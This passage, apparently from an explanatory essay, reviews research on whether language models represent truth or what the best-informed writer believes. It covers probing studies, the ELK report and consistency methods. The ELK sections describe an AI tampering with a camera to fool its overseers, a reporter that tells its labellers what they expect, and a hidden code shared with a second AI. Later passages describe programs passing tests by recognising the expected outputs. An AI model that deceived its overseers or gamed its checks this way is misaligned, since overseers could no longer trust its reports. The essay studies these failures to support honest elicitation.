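Even if a variable would lower the loss, a model may not learn it in training. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a miniature language to study this. Every text has four tokens: a subject, its answer, a second subject and its answer, such as France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo. Each subject has one correct answer. With probability ρ, both answers in a text are correct, and otherwise both are random. A hidden bit, T, which never appears in the text, determines whether the answers are correct or random.

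Consider the model's prediction of the fourth token. If it ignores T, the best it can do is to give the correct answer a probability of about ρ and spread the rest thinly over all the possible answers. If it knows T, it can predict the correct answer with certainty in the correct texts, at no loss, and spread its probability evenly in the random ones. Ravfogel and colleagues show that, when there are many possible answers, knowing T lowers the average loss by

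H₂(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

which is exactly the uncertainty about the bit. The gain is largest at ρ = 0.5, where it is 0.69 nats. At ρ = 0.99, the setting of their main experiment, it is about 0.056 nats, close to the 0.06 that separating questions contribute in the five-writer example.

The model can work out T by checking whether the first answer fits the first subject. This requires knowing the correct answers, so training went through two phases. Within about 1,000 batches of examples, the model had memorised the facts and predicted the correct second answer with near certainty in both kinds of text. These predictions were poor in the random texts, where the second answer was almost never the correct one. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, a linear probe could suddenly tell the two kinds of text apart from the activations. At about the same time, the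 model began to give the correct answer a lower probability in the random texts. T took longer to appear in the activations when random texts were rarer, but it did appear at ρ = 0.999, where by the same formula it lowers the loss by only about 0.008 nats. So training can find a variable that lowers the loss very little, at least in a language with little else to learn.

The network in the experiment was a tiny transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Before it predicts the second answer, it averages the lists of numbers for the first subject and the first answer. Training gives a subject and its usual answer partly opposite numbers, so a correct pair mostly cancels and a mismatched pair leaves a larger remainder. The network then rescales the result to a standard length. After a correct pair, the signal for the second answer makes up more of that length, so it is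 stronger and the prediction is sharper. The probe worked only on the rescaled activations.

Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that this mechanism probably doesn't carry over unchanged to large models, but some of its consequences do. They gave Meta's Llama 3 8B simple sentences about which languages people speak. After two false sentences, the probability of the correct word in the next one was about 4.5 times lower than after two true ones. When they shifted the model's activations along the direction that separates true from false sentences, the probability of the correct word tended to rise, even after false sentences.

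This matters in real text only if falsehoods cluster, so that one false statement makes another more likely. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for clustering in a corpus of 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked each mention of an event as certain to have happened, certain not to have happened, or something in between. About 2.1% of the mentions marked as certain either way were marked as certain not to have happened. Two mentions from the same article both had this label about twice as often as they would if the labels were scattered at random. But the labels record how an article presents an event, not whether the article is right. An article that accurately reports "The minister did not resign" mentions an event that did not happen. The corpus therefore shows that denials cluster, which is only indirect evidence that false statements do.

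In their experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues define the correct answer as the one that appears most often with a subject in training. Since the errors are random, the most frequent answer is also the true one and the one the best writer would give, so the data cannot separate the two hypotheses. A model that learned the lighthouse's height this way from the twelve guidebooks would store 31 metres and treat a text that gave 34 as unreliable. The model in the experiment uses its hidden bit to predict the writer, since it gives the correct answer a lower probability in a text that starts with an error.

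### Errors that follow a rule

Real errors are often not random, as the 40 studies that found 48 human chromosomes show. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, a preprint with a single author, compares random and non-random errors. The main corpora contain 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors are random in one version of the corpus, while in the other they are coherent, meaning that they all follow one false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on each version and measured how much probability they gave to the correct solution.

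Measuring this takes some care. The usual method is to compare the correct answer with one wrong answer and count how often the model prefers the correct one. If an error can take 12 forms, though, a model that merely copies the frequencies in its training data gives the correct answer 0.5 and each wrong form about 0.04. It then wins every comparison without any preference for the truth. Krestnikov instead adds up every wrong answer that the error generator could have produced:

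share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong answer) over all possible wrong answers)

A model that copies frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many forms the errors take.

Against random errors, the largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution a share of 59.0%. The pairwise comparison on the same model gave 87.4%. The share was 59.4% on a second corpus with a different generator, so the preference at that size is probably real but modest. On the main corpus, the smaller models had shares between 18.6% and 44.1%. These low shares are partly due to a flaw in the measure at small sizes, because a very small model gives some probability to wrong answers that never occurred. Even a model with 3.5 million parameters that had seen no errors reached only 64.1% on a comparable test.

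The correct solution had no advantage over the coherent false rules of the main corpora at any size. The models preferred it in 43.5% to 48.8% of comparisons. The wrong solutions were slightly shorter, which makes them more probable, but when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the range was still 46.7% to 49.3%. When the false rule was more common than the correct one, the models followed it. They preferred the false system in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions were wrong, and in 90% when 80% were wrong. Krestnikov also found no preference for the correct version in Wikipedia paragraphs where every "France" had become "Japan" and every "Paris" had become "Tokyo". The one exception was a false rule that spoiled only the first multiplication in a derivation. At the largest size, the models preferred the correct solution over that rule in 55.6% of comparisons, and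 Krestnikov has no explanation for it.

This experiment is a controlled case of the equal-loss argument. Half the texts follow one rule and half follow another, and nothing in the problems indicates which rule the next solution will follow, so a model minimizes its loss by giving each rule half the probability. Knowing which rule is correct would not lower the loss further. But when the errors are random, the correct answer is the only one a model can work out from the problem.

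A further experiment supports this explanation, with some complications. Krestnikov kept the set of possible wrong answers fixed, at about 17 per problem, and changed only how the corpus chose among them. One corpus chose at random. In another, the last digit of a number in the problem determined the wrong answer, so a model could learn which one to expect. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters gave the correct answer 54.5% to 56.8% of the probability when the choice was random, and 43.1% to 44.7% when it was learnable.

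In a model with 474 million parameters, the correct answer was still about twice as probable as the particular wrong answer used in the corpus, so the second result doesn't mean that the models had come to believe the errors. The low share came partly from probability on other wrong answers, and Krestnikov says it may reflect lower confidence in the correct arithmetic rather than a shift towards the false system. The two corpora also contained different problems.

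The paper's title refers to an explanation that Krestnikov no longer claims to have shown. Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it, and random errors are hard to compress because a model must memorise them one by one. A single false rule, however, is as short as the correct one. Training might therefore favour whichever system of answers has the shorter description, and so favour true answers only when the errors are harder to compress. An earlier version of the paper supported this with an experiment in which the wrong solutions followed one to ten different false rules. As the explanation predicted, pairwise accuracy rose from 47% with one rule to 79% with two and 90% with ten. But the share of probability on the correct solution was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. Pairwise accuracy had risen only because the probability on wrong answers was split among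 more of them. A second experiment, with false rules of increasing length, failed in the same way. The current version keeps compression as the motivation for the design, and concludes that the models fail to filter out "consistent or learnable false structure", not falsehood in general.

Unlike most real texts, Krestnikov's contain no clues about who wrote them, so a model can't learn that one group of writers is better than another.

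### Learning whom to trust

Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned a model in two stages, using random tags to mark definitions as reliable or unreliable. In the first stage, trusting the reliable tag lowered the loss. The second stage had no questions about its new definitions, so trusting the tag no longer improved prediction, but the model trusted it anyway.

In a variation, the tags were correct for only 95% of the definitions, so some definitions tagged reliable contradicted the answers in the training data, and some tagged unreliable agreed with them. When asked whom a string stood for, the model followed the contradicted definitions tagged reliable more than the confirmed definitions tagged unreliable. These are small separating questions, because the usually reliable source gives one answer and the rest of the evidence gives another. When the tags carried no information, the model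 followed the evidence. A model that weighted both properly might also trust a source with a 95% record over a little contrary evidence, so this result does not establish a best-source variable. But it shows that learned trust in a source can outweigh facts that the model has seen.

The unexplained success of the third, unfamiliar tag complicates this. The model may have mostly learned to distrust the unreliable tag, without gaining extra trust in the reliable one. But that wouldn't explain why the reliable tag did better than the unfamiliar one when the experimenters mixed both stages into one.

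The model also may not store any record of its sources. In the standard setting, a linear probe on the activations during a question could not recover which tag had marked the definition, or whether there had been a definition at all. Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that the model is unlikely to look up the source when it answers. They suggest, as one explanation, that the first stage leaves the model in a state where learning from a reliable definition also changes its answers to related questions. This fits their finding that the adjustments from a definition and from its questions pointed in more similar directions for the reliable tag. If trust works this way in pretraining, a model could favour good writers without representing who they are or what they believe.

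Much of the later research on trust names the source in the prompt. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributed a wrong answer to a source and varied the source's stated reliability. Google's Gemma deferred to the wrong answer 1.3% of the time when the source was described as 20% accurate, and 58.6% of the time when it was described as 90% accurate. For Anthropic's Claude, the rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%. A third model deferred at similar rates whether the stated reliability was low or high.

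In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog* (2026), two models moved towards a predictor's answer even when the prompt gave its accuracy as 0%, although Bayes' rule would then exclude that answer. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark that distinguishes models that misjudge a news site's reliability from models that judge it correctly but underuse that judgement. The distinction would also matter for pretraining, since a model might know which writers are good and still not weigh them properly. But all of these experiments test how a model handles a claim in its prompt, and trust acquired in training may work differently.

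### Truthful writers as a group

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that models learn truth by grouping similar writers. No writer is right about everything. The BBC may be reliable on vaccines and a mathematics journal on theorems. To have a general notion of truth, a model must therefore connect writers who are truthful in different fields, which it can do if they share some features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. Joshi and colleagues call such a group a persona. A model that recognises the truthful persona from a text can continue it truthfully, and one that recognises an untruthful persona can continue it with conspiracy theories.

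They offer two pieces of evidence from Alpaca, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions. First, a probe on its activations could predict from the question alone whether the coming answer would be truthful. It scored about 65% on a measure that combines precision and recall, which is not far above chance. Since there was no answer yet, the probe must have picked up something about the question, perhaps its style or a false assumption in it. Second, fine-tuning the model on truthful answers to some questions about common misconceptions made it more truthful on unrelated ones. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. On questions from another dataset, the share rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, although fine-tuning on false answers reduced it to 31%. The authors note that "no"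 is often the right answer in the first dataset, so part of the gain may come from that pattern.

Joshi and colleagues also created writers whose beliefs they controlled. The writers produced equations with made-up operators, each of which had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction. In one version of the data, some writers used the true meanings at least 80% of the time and others at most 20% of the time. In another, every writer was right about some operators and wrong about others, with little overlap between writers, so there was no truthful group. The researchers trained small models on these equations, but left out some writers' equations for one operator.

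In the world with a truthful group, the models predicted that a writer who had been right about the other operators would also be right about the withheld one. In the world without such a group, they predicted that the most truthful writer would be wrong, apparently because the most similar writer in the training data was wrong about that operator. The models had seen the true meaning of every operator in both worlds, but without a group of writers who were usually right, nothing in the training data marked that meaning as true.

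In the world with a truthful group, probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the activations before the model answered, whichever writer it was imitating. For one untruthful writer, probes recovered the true answer 93% of the time and the false one 96% of the time, compared with 48% and 25% for the answers of unrelated operations. So the model seems to compute both answers and then choose the one that suits the writer. This is roughly what the loss calculation predicts when a text might follow either answer. Finding the true answer in the activations therefore doesn't show which variable the model uses to identify it as true.

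The persona account fits the best-source hypothesis better than the truth hypothesis. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text consistent with facts that most experts in a field agree on, so a truthful persona represents what reliable people would write. In 1950, that persona would have said that humans have 48 chromosomes, though they have 46. The account could still allow for a truth variable if the features that truthful writers share included being right about outcomes that other texts record. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether the persona captures truth or only superficial features that go with it, and their evidence does not settle the question.

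### Votes and evidence

The persona account leaves open how a model combines writers who belong to the same persona but disagree. Owain Evans defends the aggregation view in his dialogue, on which the model takes something like a majority vote among them. He discusses a simplified picture, suggested by Andrew Trask, in which a model has memorised its training passages and answers a question by a vote among them, giving more weight to passages that resemble the question. Fine-tuning for truthfulness then adds weight to the kinds of passage that led to correct answers. As partial support, Evans cites RETRO, a Google DeepMind model that looks up similar documents before it predicts each stretch of text. RETRO predicted text about as well as OpenAI's earlier large model GPT-3, with 25 times fewer parameters.

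The aggregation view implies that a model can differ from its best writer and still have no truth variable of the fullest kind. On the five writers' separating questions, a weighted vote would overrule the specialist, as a truth variable would. In the suspect case, three people each say "guilty", but their evidence together points to innocence. The vote would be "guilty" whatever the weights, and only a model that combined the pieces of evidence could answer "not guilty". If both texts are in the corpus, a probe that overruled the specialist would be evidence only against the best-source variable, while a probe that returned "not guilty" would also be evidence against the aggregation view.

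Evans describes three ways besides voting that a model might weigh evidence without writing out its reasoning. It might judge a claim by trained intuition, as an experienced scientist does. It might reason internally when asked a question, such as whether President Eisenhower was born before George Orwell, though models of the time struggled when the birth years were close. Or it might weigh the evidence during training. If several facts in the corpus together imply an answer, a model that finds a compact way to store those facts might derive the answer as a side effect.

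The third possibility would be the most direct way for next-word prediction to produce a truth variable, since the loss would reward storing the evidence compactly, and the model would learn the conclusion in the process. Evans considers it somewhat unlikely for complex scientific questions, because models trained on a statement of the form "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A", a much simpler step than working out a lighthouse's height from five ships' logs.

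## What human labels, consistency checks and checked answers add

After pretraining, developers and researchers can use signals other than the next word. People can label answers as right or wrong, and a training loss can penalise a probe for contradicting itself. For some questions, researchers can check the answer by computer or against later events, without relying on anyone's opinion. Such a signal can favour a truth variable over a best-source variable only if the two would sometimes score differently on it.

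### Labels from people

A human label is also a text by a writer. If a labeller looks up the lighthouse in a guidebook and marks "The lighthouse is 31 metres tall" as true, training rewards the model for agreeing with the guidebook. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which models trained on human ratings became more convincing to people without becoming more accurate. A possible remedy is to label only the questions that people can answer reliably, and hope that a model that learns to answer those honestly will answer the rest honestly too.

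In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain how this could fail. They imagine an AI that operates the machinery of a vault protecting a diamond. The AI's core is a predictor, a model that takes some camera footage and a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI carries out the plans whose predicted footage people like. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The footage would still look fine, but the predictor could hardly have predicted that footage correctly unless something inside it reflected the tampering.

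So the researchers attach a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to know the answer. To study what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by arrows that show how they depend on each other. A person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, while the predictor's might have a variable for what is at each point in space.

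One kind of reporter, the direct translator, works out the person's variable from the predictor's variables, for instance by going through the points until it finds the diamond. Another, the human simulator, takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and works out what a person who had seen them would conclude. If a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and we ask whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

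The footage plays the same role here as text does for a language model. The direct translator corresponds to reading out a truth variable. The human simulator resembles the best-source variable, but it simulates the labeller, who may know much less than the best writer on the subject.

If people label every training question correctly, both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss, but if people make mistakes, the human simulator has a lower loss. Suppose 20 of 1,000 labels are wrong in a predictable way. A reporter that gives the true answer a probability of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01 on each correct label and 4.6 on each wrong one, for a total of about 102 nats. A reporter that gives 0.99 to whatever the labeller would write has a total loss of about 10.

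Even with perfect labels, the human simulator may be easier to learn. In 2021 Christiano illustrated this with made-up numbers. A model that predicts the world well already predicts people, so specifying how to look up what a person would answer might take only 1,000 more bits. Specifying how to translate the model's own picture of the world into English might take 10,000. If training favors models with shorter descriptions, it favors the human simulator.

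Christiano's proposed fix was to use the translation to help the model learn about people. The model learns both kinds of answer, the translated one and the predicted human one, before it has learned how people use language. Training then requires the two to agree. Perhaps one in 2^10,000 of the people the model could imagine would use words exactly as the translation does, so this requirement supplies about 10,000 bits of information about people that the model would otherwise have had to learn separately. That offsets the information needed to specify the translation. At best, training then favours neither kind of answer, and a further step would have to favour the honest one.

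*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which came out of work with Christiano, describes many ways the scheme can fail. In one repaired version, the two answers must agree only when the person in the model could understand the question. But a model can meet that requirement by representing people as having "rocks for brains", so that they understand nothing. Passing the check would then carry no information about how people use language, and the saving would disappear.

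### Better labellers

If labellers know too little, the researchers could find labellers who know more. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label what happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 90 and 17 finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the label wrong, while the direct translator gets it right, so the training data now favour the direct translator.

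But the data favour the direct translator only over a simulator of an ordinary observer. A stronger simulator does the best inference it can with the concepts that people have. It checks all one hundred weaknesses, finds number 9 and gives the operator's label. It will miss some tampering in training, but only where the predictor missed it too, and there the direct translator is also wrong. The two reporters give different answers only when the AI uses something that people have no concept of. The example in the report is a fact about transistors that lets the AI corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to a person. Only the direct translator would report this, but no human operator could have produced a training example of it.

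Next, the labellers could get help from AI systems that do research and explain the results, but the simulator can then simulate people with that help. Christiano and colleagues suggest that training may discover things more efficiently than anything resembling human science, in which case the AI would always know some things that its assisted labellers did not. In the terms used here, each improvement replaces one writer with a better-informed one. A model can match the new labels by estimating what that writer believes, so the labels never require it to go beyond what the labellers believe.

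The remaining option is to penalise the simulator for the computation it uses. Simulating a person's whole chain of reasoning takes a lot of computation, whereas the direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. Christiano and colleagues think this penalty is more promising than their other ideas, although it would need training questions that are hard enough for the saving to matter. The argument is weaker for a language model, because if pretraining has already produced a best-source variable, reading it off takes as little computation as reading off a truth variable.

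"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers rewarding reporters that answer early in the predictor's computation, before it has worked out what the camera will show. The trouble is that a reporter could answer "yes" as soon as it finds that either the diamond will be safe or people will believe it is. If a thief disables the camera before stealing the diamond, this reporter can answer before the predictor has worked out the theft. Its "yes" means something like "safe or believed safe", so it is true even though the diamond is stolen, just as a thought that means "dog or fox" is true of a fox.

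### Rewarding varied answers

The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions in the January and February after the report came out. Its *ELK prize results* lists 197 proposals, 32 of which won $5,000 to $20,000. One family of proposals started from two situations with identical footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other the thief has hacked the camera and taken it. Asked whether the diamond is safe, the human simulator must answer "yes" both times, while the direct translator answers "yes" and then "no". The direct translator's answers vary more, so one could reward a reporter for answers that are hard to predict or that change when the predictor's internal state changes.

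A reporter can earn that reward without revealing whether the diamond is safe. Suppose the footage would leave a person 70% sure that it is. A simulator can use the predictor's activations as a source of random numbers and answer "yes" 70% of the time. If the diamond is safe in 70% of the situations with this footage, the direct translator also answers "yes" 70% of the time. The two sets of answers are equally varied and both change with the activations, but the simulator's answers have no connection with where the diamond is. The Alignment Research Center gave the best of these proposals an honourable mention but no prize.

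Other entrants required the reporter's answers to be useful to a second AI, for example in guessing the predictor's activations, which rules out random answers. But the reporter could agree on a code with the second AI and hide information in answers that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The centre thought this required a stronger assumption than the random-number trick did, and awarded prizes to proposals that only such a code could defeat.

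Another family of methods tried to extrapolate from weaker labellers to stronger ones. Researchers label the data with a careless evaluator, a careful one, and a careful one with more time, and tag each label with the quality of its evaluator. They then ask the model for answers under a tag better than any in the data. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a similar method, which tries to elicit what an ideal evaluator would answer. The centre's objection to the idea was that the simplest way to fit tagged labels is probably to model the process that produced them, and that process never produced the top tag. It is hard to predict what a model will do with an unfamiliar tag, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues found in their experiment with tagged definitions.

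### Consistency

If labels carry the labeller's beliefs into the model, it is natural to try doing without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, use the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They take a question such as "Are cats mammals?", complete it once with "Yes" and once with "No", and feed both versions to a model. From the activations of each version they subtract the average over all versions with the same ending, so that the difference between the words "Yes" and "No" mostly drops out. A linear probe then turns each set of activations into a probability, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. The probe trains on the loss

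loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. The second term keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.1 the loss is 0.01, with both at 0.5 it is 0.25, and with both at 0.9 it is 1.45. Burns and colleagues call the method contrast-consistent search.

Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ doesn't change the loss, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means true. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues took whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, though they describe how statements joined by "and" could in principle settle which reading is right. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with the correct labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before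 the test questions. For one model, UnifiedQA, this lowered the accuracy of its direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's went from 82.1% to 83.8%. So the probe wasn't just detecting what the model was about to output. But a run of wrong answers is evidence about whoever is writing the current text, not about what the best-informed writer believes, so a probe that tracked those beliefs would also have held steady.

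Any coherent believer satisfies the loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove something more general. Take any rule that sorts questions into yes and no, and let h be 1 for yes and 0 for no. Set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two probabilities sum to one and the smaller of them is zero, so the loss is

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

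which is the lowest value possible. The rule could be "is it true?", but it could also be "did a leading cytologist of 1950 believe it?" That cytologist accepted "Humans have 48 chromosomes" and rejected its negation, and a probe that followed him would have a loss of zero.

If anything, the loss is lower for the best-source variable. In the earlier example of a subject with a single writer, the best-source variable was 0.99 and the truth variable 0.892, which give losses of about 0.0001 and 0.012 by the formula above. The truth variable has the higher loss because it includes the chance that the writer is wrong. A probe can push either variable towards 0 or 1 with larger weights, so this advantage may be small in practice.

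Farquhar and colleagues also tested such probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They asked the model whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. Many of the probes learned to distinguish Banana from Shed, and their accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. The researchers then added the opinion of a character called Alice, introduced as an expert whom everyone agrees with and copies. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and did badly on the reviews.

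Although Alice looks like a best-informed writer, Farquhar and colleagues warn against reading this result as evidence of a best-source variable, because the probe may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt. In a subtler version, Alice answered questions about the topics of texts correctly, except that she always got companies wrong because she disliked capitalism. The final question did not include her answer. Almost half of the consistency probes, which differed only in their random starting values, still predicted Alice's answer on texts about companies. Simpler methods that ignored consistency mostly gave the correct topic.

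In these experiments, the loss doesn't distinguish truth from a character's opinion, and the probe tends to find whichever is more prominent. The model could still have had a truth variable. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the original method assumes that knowledge is the most prominent difference left after removing the one between "Yes" and "No". The paper tries to remove other prominent differences by grouping similar prompts and averaging within each group.

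Stricter consistency checks could help more than we would expect from the two-term loss, because a best-source variable takes its answers from different people. Suppose the best geologist believes that an island is entirely limestone, the best historian believes that the builders of its lighthouse used only stone from the island, and the best architect believes that the tower contains no limestone. At most two of these beliefs can be true, so coherent probabilities for them can add up to no more than 2. A best-source variable could give 0.9 to each, or 2.7 in total. Checks across subjects could therefore expose a best-source variable, which comparing a statement with its negation can't do. Passing these checks wouldn't rule out a best-source variable, since experts usually agree, and failing them wouldn't prove there is one, since a model's own estimates may be incoherent too. A variable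 that represents the beliefs of an imagined single expert on all three subjects would also pass.

### A single concept behind the labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, ask more of the answers than that they avoid contradiction. Their method gives a set of statements provisional labels, true or false, and scores the whole set by

score = α × (how well the model predicts each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions)

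where α sets the balance. A search procedure changes labels one at a time to raise the score. If the labels follow a single idea that the model already has, such as mathematical correctness, each label is easy to predict from the rest. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels it has produced.

The unsupervised method worked as well as fine-tuning on the correct labels on a test of common misconceptions and a test of school mathematics. The third task was to identify whether a blog post's author was a man or a woman, and five human annotators were right about 60% of the time. Training on their labels did poorly, while the unsupervised method reached about 80%, the same as training on the true answers. So the method can bring out things a model has learned that its labellers don't know.

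That is evidence against a model that only simulates its labellers, but it is less clearly evidence for a truth variable. A model that represents the best-informed writer could give the same labels, since bloggers know their own gender and well-informed writers don't share common misconceptions. "What the right person would say" is also a single idea, so labels that followed it would predict one another just as well. The method works only when the idea is salient to the model. When Wen and colleagues defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, the method did no better than chance.

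Canavan and colleagues tested this family of methods on harder material. In one set, each statement by a politician or public figure was either accurate or inaccurate and, independently, leaned left or right. The prompt specified whether to judge accuracy or political leaning, but most methods picked up the leaning even when the prompt specified accuracy. In another set, they added a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random, and performance dropped. None of the methods they tried, including combinations of several, was reliable.

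### Few candidates and hard questions

In December 2022 Burns responded to the worry that a consistency check might find the wrong believer's views. He suggested that a model will regularly represent only a few things that behave like truth. It may be useful for the model to represent whether a statement is true and what a person would say about it, but not what Bill Gates would think of it, unless the prompt mentions him. If researchers can find all these candidates, they only need to choose among them. Burns guessed that choosing would take one to three bits of information, enough to pick one of two to eight candidates, and thought that even ten bits, enough for 1,024 candidates, would make little difference.

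To choose between the features, Burns proposed using questions whose answers no human knows. On those, the feature for what a human would say should be near 0.5, while the feature for what the model believes could be near 0 or 1. A researcher could therefore tell the two apart without knowing the answers. Burns had in mind future models with superhuman knowledge. He suspected that the truth-like features in the models of the time roughly represented what a human would say is true.

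One objection is that a simulated human can be confident and wrong. People who see a diamond in the vault's footage are sure it is there, so the feature for their opinion would be near 1. Burns replied that researchers can choose questions on which people have no real opinion. This works against a simple human simulator, but it is less effective against a best-source variable, since experts have hunches about things that nobody has tested. If the leading toxicologist would guess that an untested compound is toxic, the model's estimate of her opinion could be 0.9. Researchers would need questions on which even the experts had no hunch.

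A simulator that does the best inference it can with human concepts is even harder to distinguish from a model that represents truth. It would assign near-certainty to the answer to a multiplication that nobody had worked out, such as 6,841 × 7,393. Burns's test can therefore rule out that a model represents only existing opinions, but not that it predicts what a person would conclude after enough work.

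The probe also has to be able to return an uncertain answer, but the loss used in contrast-consistent search penalises such answers. A probe that returned 0.5 for both versions of an unanswerable question would have a loss of 0.25, compared with 0.01 for one that returned 0.9 and 0.1 for no reason. Researchers would therefore need to train the probe on answerable questions and hope it stays calibrated on unanswerable ones. Canavan and colleagues ran a similar test, mixing solutions to mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to happen, for which a good method should return middling values. All the existing methods they tried did significantly worse on the mixture than on ordinary datasets.

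Farquhar and colleagues dispute that there are only a few candidates. They argue that representing superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and that models can represent a great many features at once. By Burns's count, choosing among a million candidates would take only 20 bits, so having many matters little if the search finds every candidate.

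The search seems the weaker point. Burns suggested finding one truth-like feature and then looking for another that is uncorrelated with it. In the five-writer example, the pooled answer and the specialist's answer agree on 96.5% of questions. Each is "yes" half the time, so their correlation is 2 × 0.965 − 1 = 0.93. If the search found the best-source variable first, the rule against correlated features would exclude the truth variable.

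Christiano agreed with much of Burns's plan but thought the choice between labels and consistency mattered less than how simply a model encodes the truth. If the truth lies along a single direction in the activations, reporting it is far simpler than any way of working out which answers will look true, and ordinary supervised probes would probably find it. If decoding the truth takes a complicated translation, unsupervised methods will have trouble finding it too. Christiano thought it more likely than not that reporting the truth will remain the simpler option for some time after models pass human level, and Burns gave a slightly broader version of the claim a 75% to 80% chance.

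This argument is strongest against a reporter that has to work out what will please its labellers. It gives less reason to expect a truth variable rather than a best-source variable, because pretraining might produce a single direction for each. The two directions are the same when one writer is the only source.

### Answers that nobody has to vouch for

A best-source variable satisfies the signals discussed so far about as well as a truth variable does, because matching someone's belief, or any coherent belief, is enough. Christiano and colleagues remark that a ground-truth label, in place of a person's judgement, would favour the direct translator. Such labels exist for some questions. A computer can run a program and compare its output with the required one. A proof checker verifies every step of a formal proof and accepts or rejects it regardless of what mathematicians think of the theorem.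 A forecast for December can be checked against what happens that month.

Developers use such checks through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. In the simplest form,

adjustment = (reward − average reward) × ∇ log P(attempt)

where ∇ log P(attempt) is the change to the model's parameters that most increases the probability of that attempt. If four out of ten programs pass their tests and a pass is worth 1, the average reward is 0.4. Training then moves the model towards each program that passed, with weight 0.6, and away from each that failed, with weight 0.4. No writer's opinion enters the formula.

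The five writers' pool and specialist disagree on 35 of 1,000 questions. The table gives the number of those 1,000 questions on which each strategy would earn a reward.

| What decides the reward | Following the specialist | Following the pool |
|---|---|---|
| A labeller who looks up the specialist's answer | 1,000 | 965 |
| A check that "yes" and "no" get opposite verdicts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A check of the answer itself | 900 | 928 |

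Only the last line favours the pool. The gain is small, as it was for recorded outcomes in pretraining. But a developer can choose the questions and train on the same kind of problem as often as necessary, whereas pretraining mixes outcomes with quotations. If some of the checks only repeat the specialist's view, the pool still earns more on the separating questions as long as more than five in nine checks are real, the same threshold as for next-word prediction.

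Most checks depend partly on people. People write the tests for a program, and if they specify the wrong output, a program can pass by matching their misunderstanding. A proof checker establishes that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but a person usually decides whether the formal theorem matches the original question. Many mathematics problems come with an answer that somebody worked out in advance, so the check compares one solution with another. For the lighthouse, someone has to go back with a tape measure and read it correctly.

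A model can also learn what a check accepts instead of what is true. A picture of the diamond passes the vault's camera check, and a program could pass its tests by recognising the inputs and returning the expected outputs. The model's variable for "what the check accepts" would agree with the truth wherever the check was sound. This is the human simulator with a machine in place of the person, though for a proof checker it is hard to see much difference between what it accepts and what is true.

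Checked answers are available for programming, mathematics, games and forecasts with a definite result, and, with more effort, for laboratory measurements. We can't get them for questions such as why a king abdicated or whether a lighthouse keeper ate herring one morning in 1851, and in most of medicine they take a long time to get. For questions like these, training on checked answers favours a truth variable only if its effect carries over from the subjects that have checks.

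### Whether the effect carries over

The Alignment Research Center was doubtful about a similar idea, which was to train a reporter in simulated worlds where the developers know the truth. If the predictor trains on both simulations and the real world, a reporter that translates honestly in the simulations may not do so in the real world. The same could happen between subjects. A model might use a variable for truth in code and a variable for what the best source would say in history, with little in its training to make it use the same one for both.

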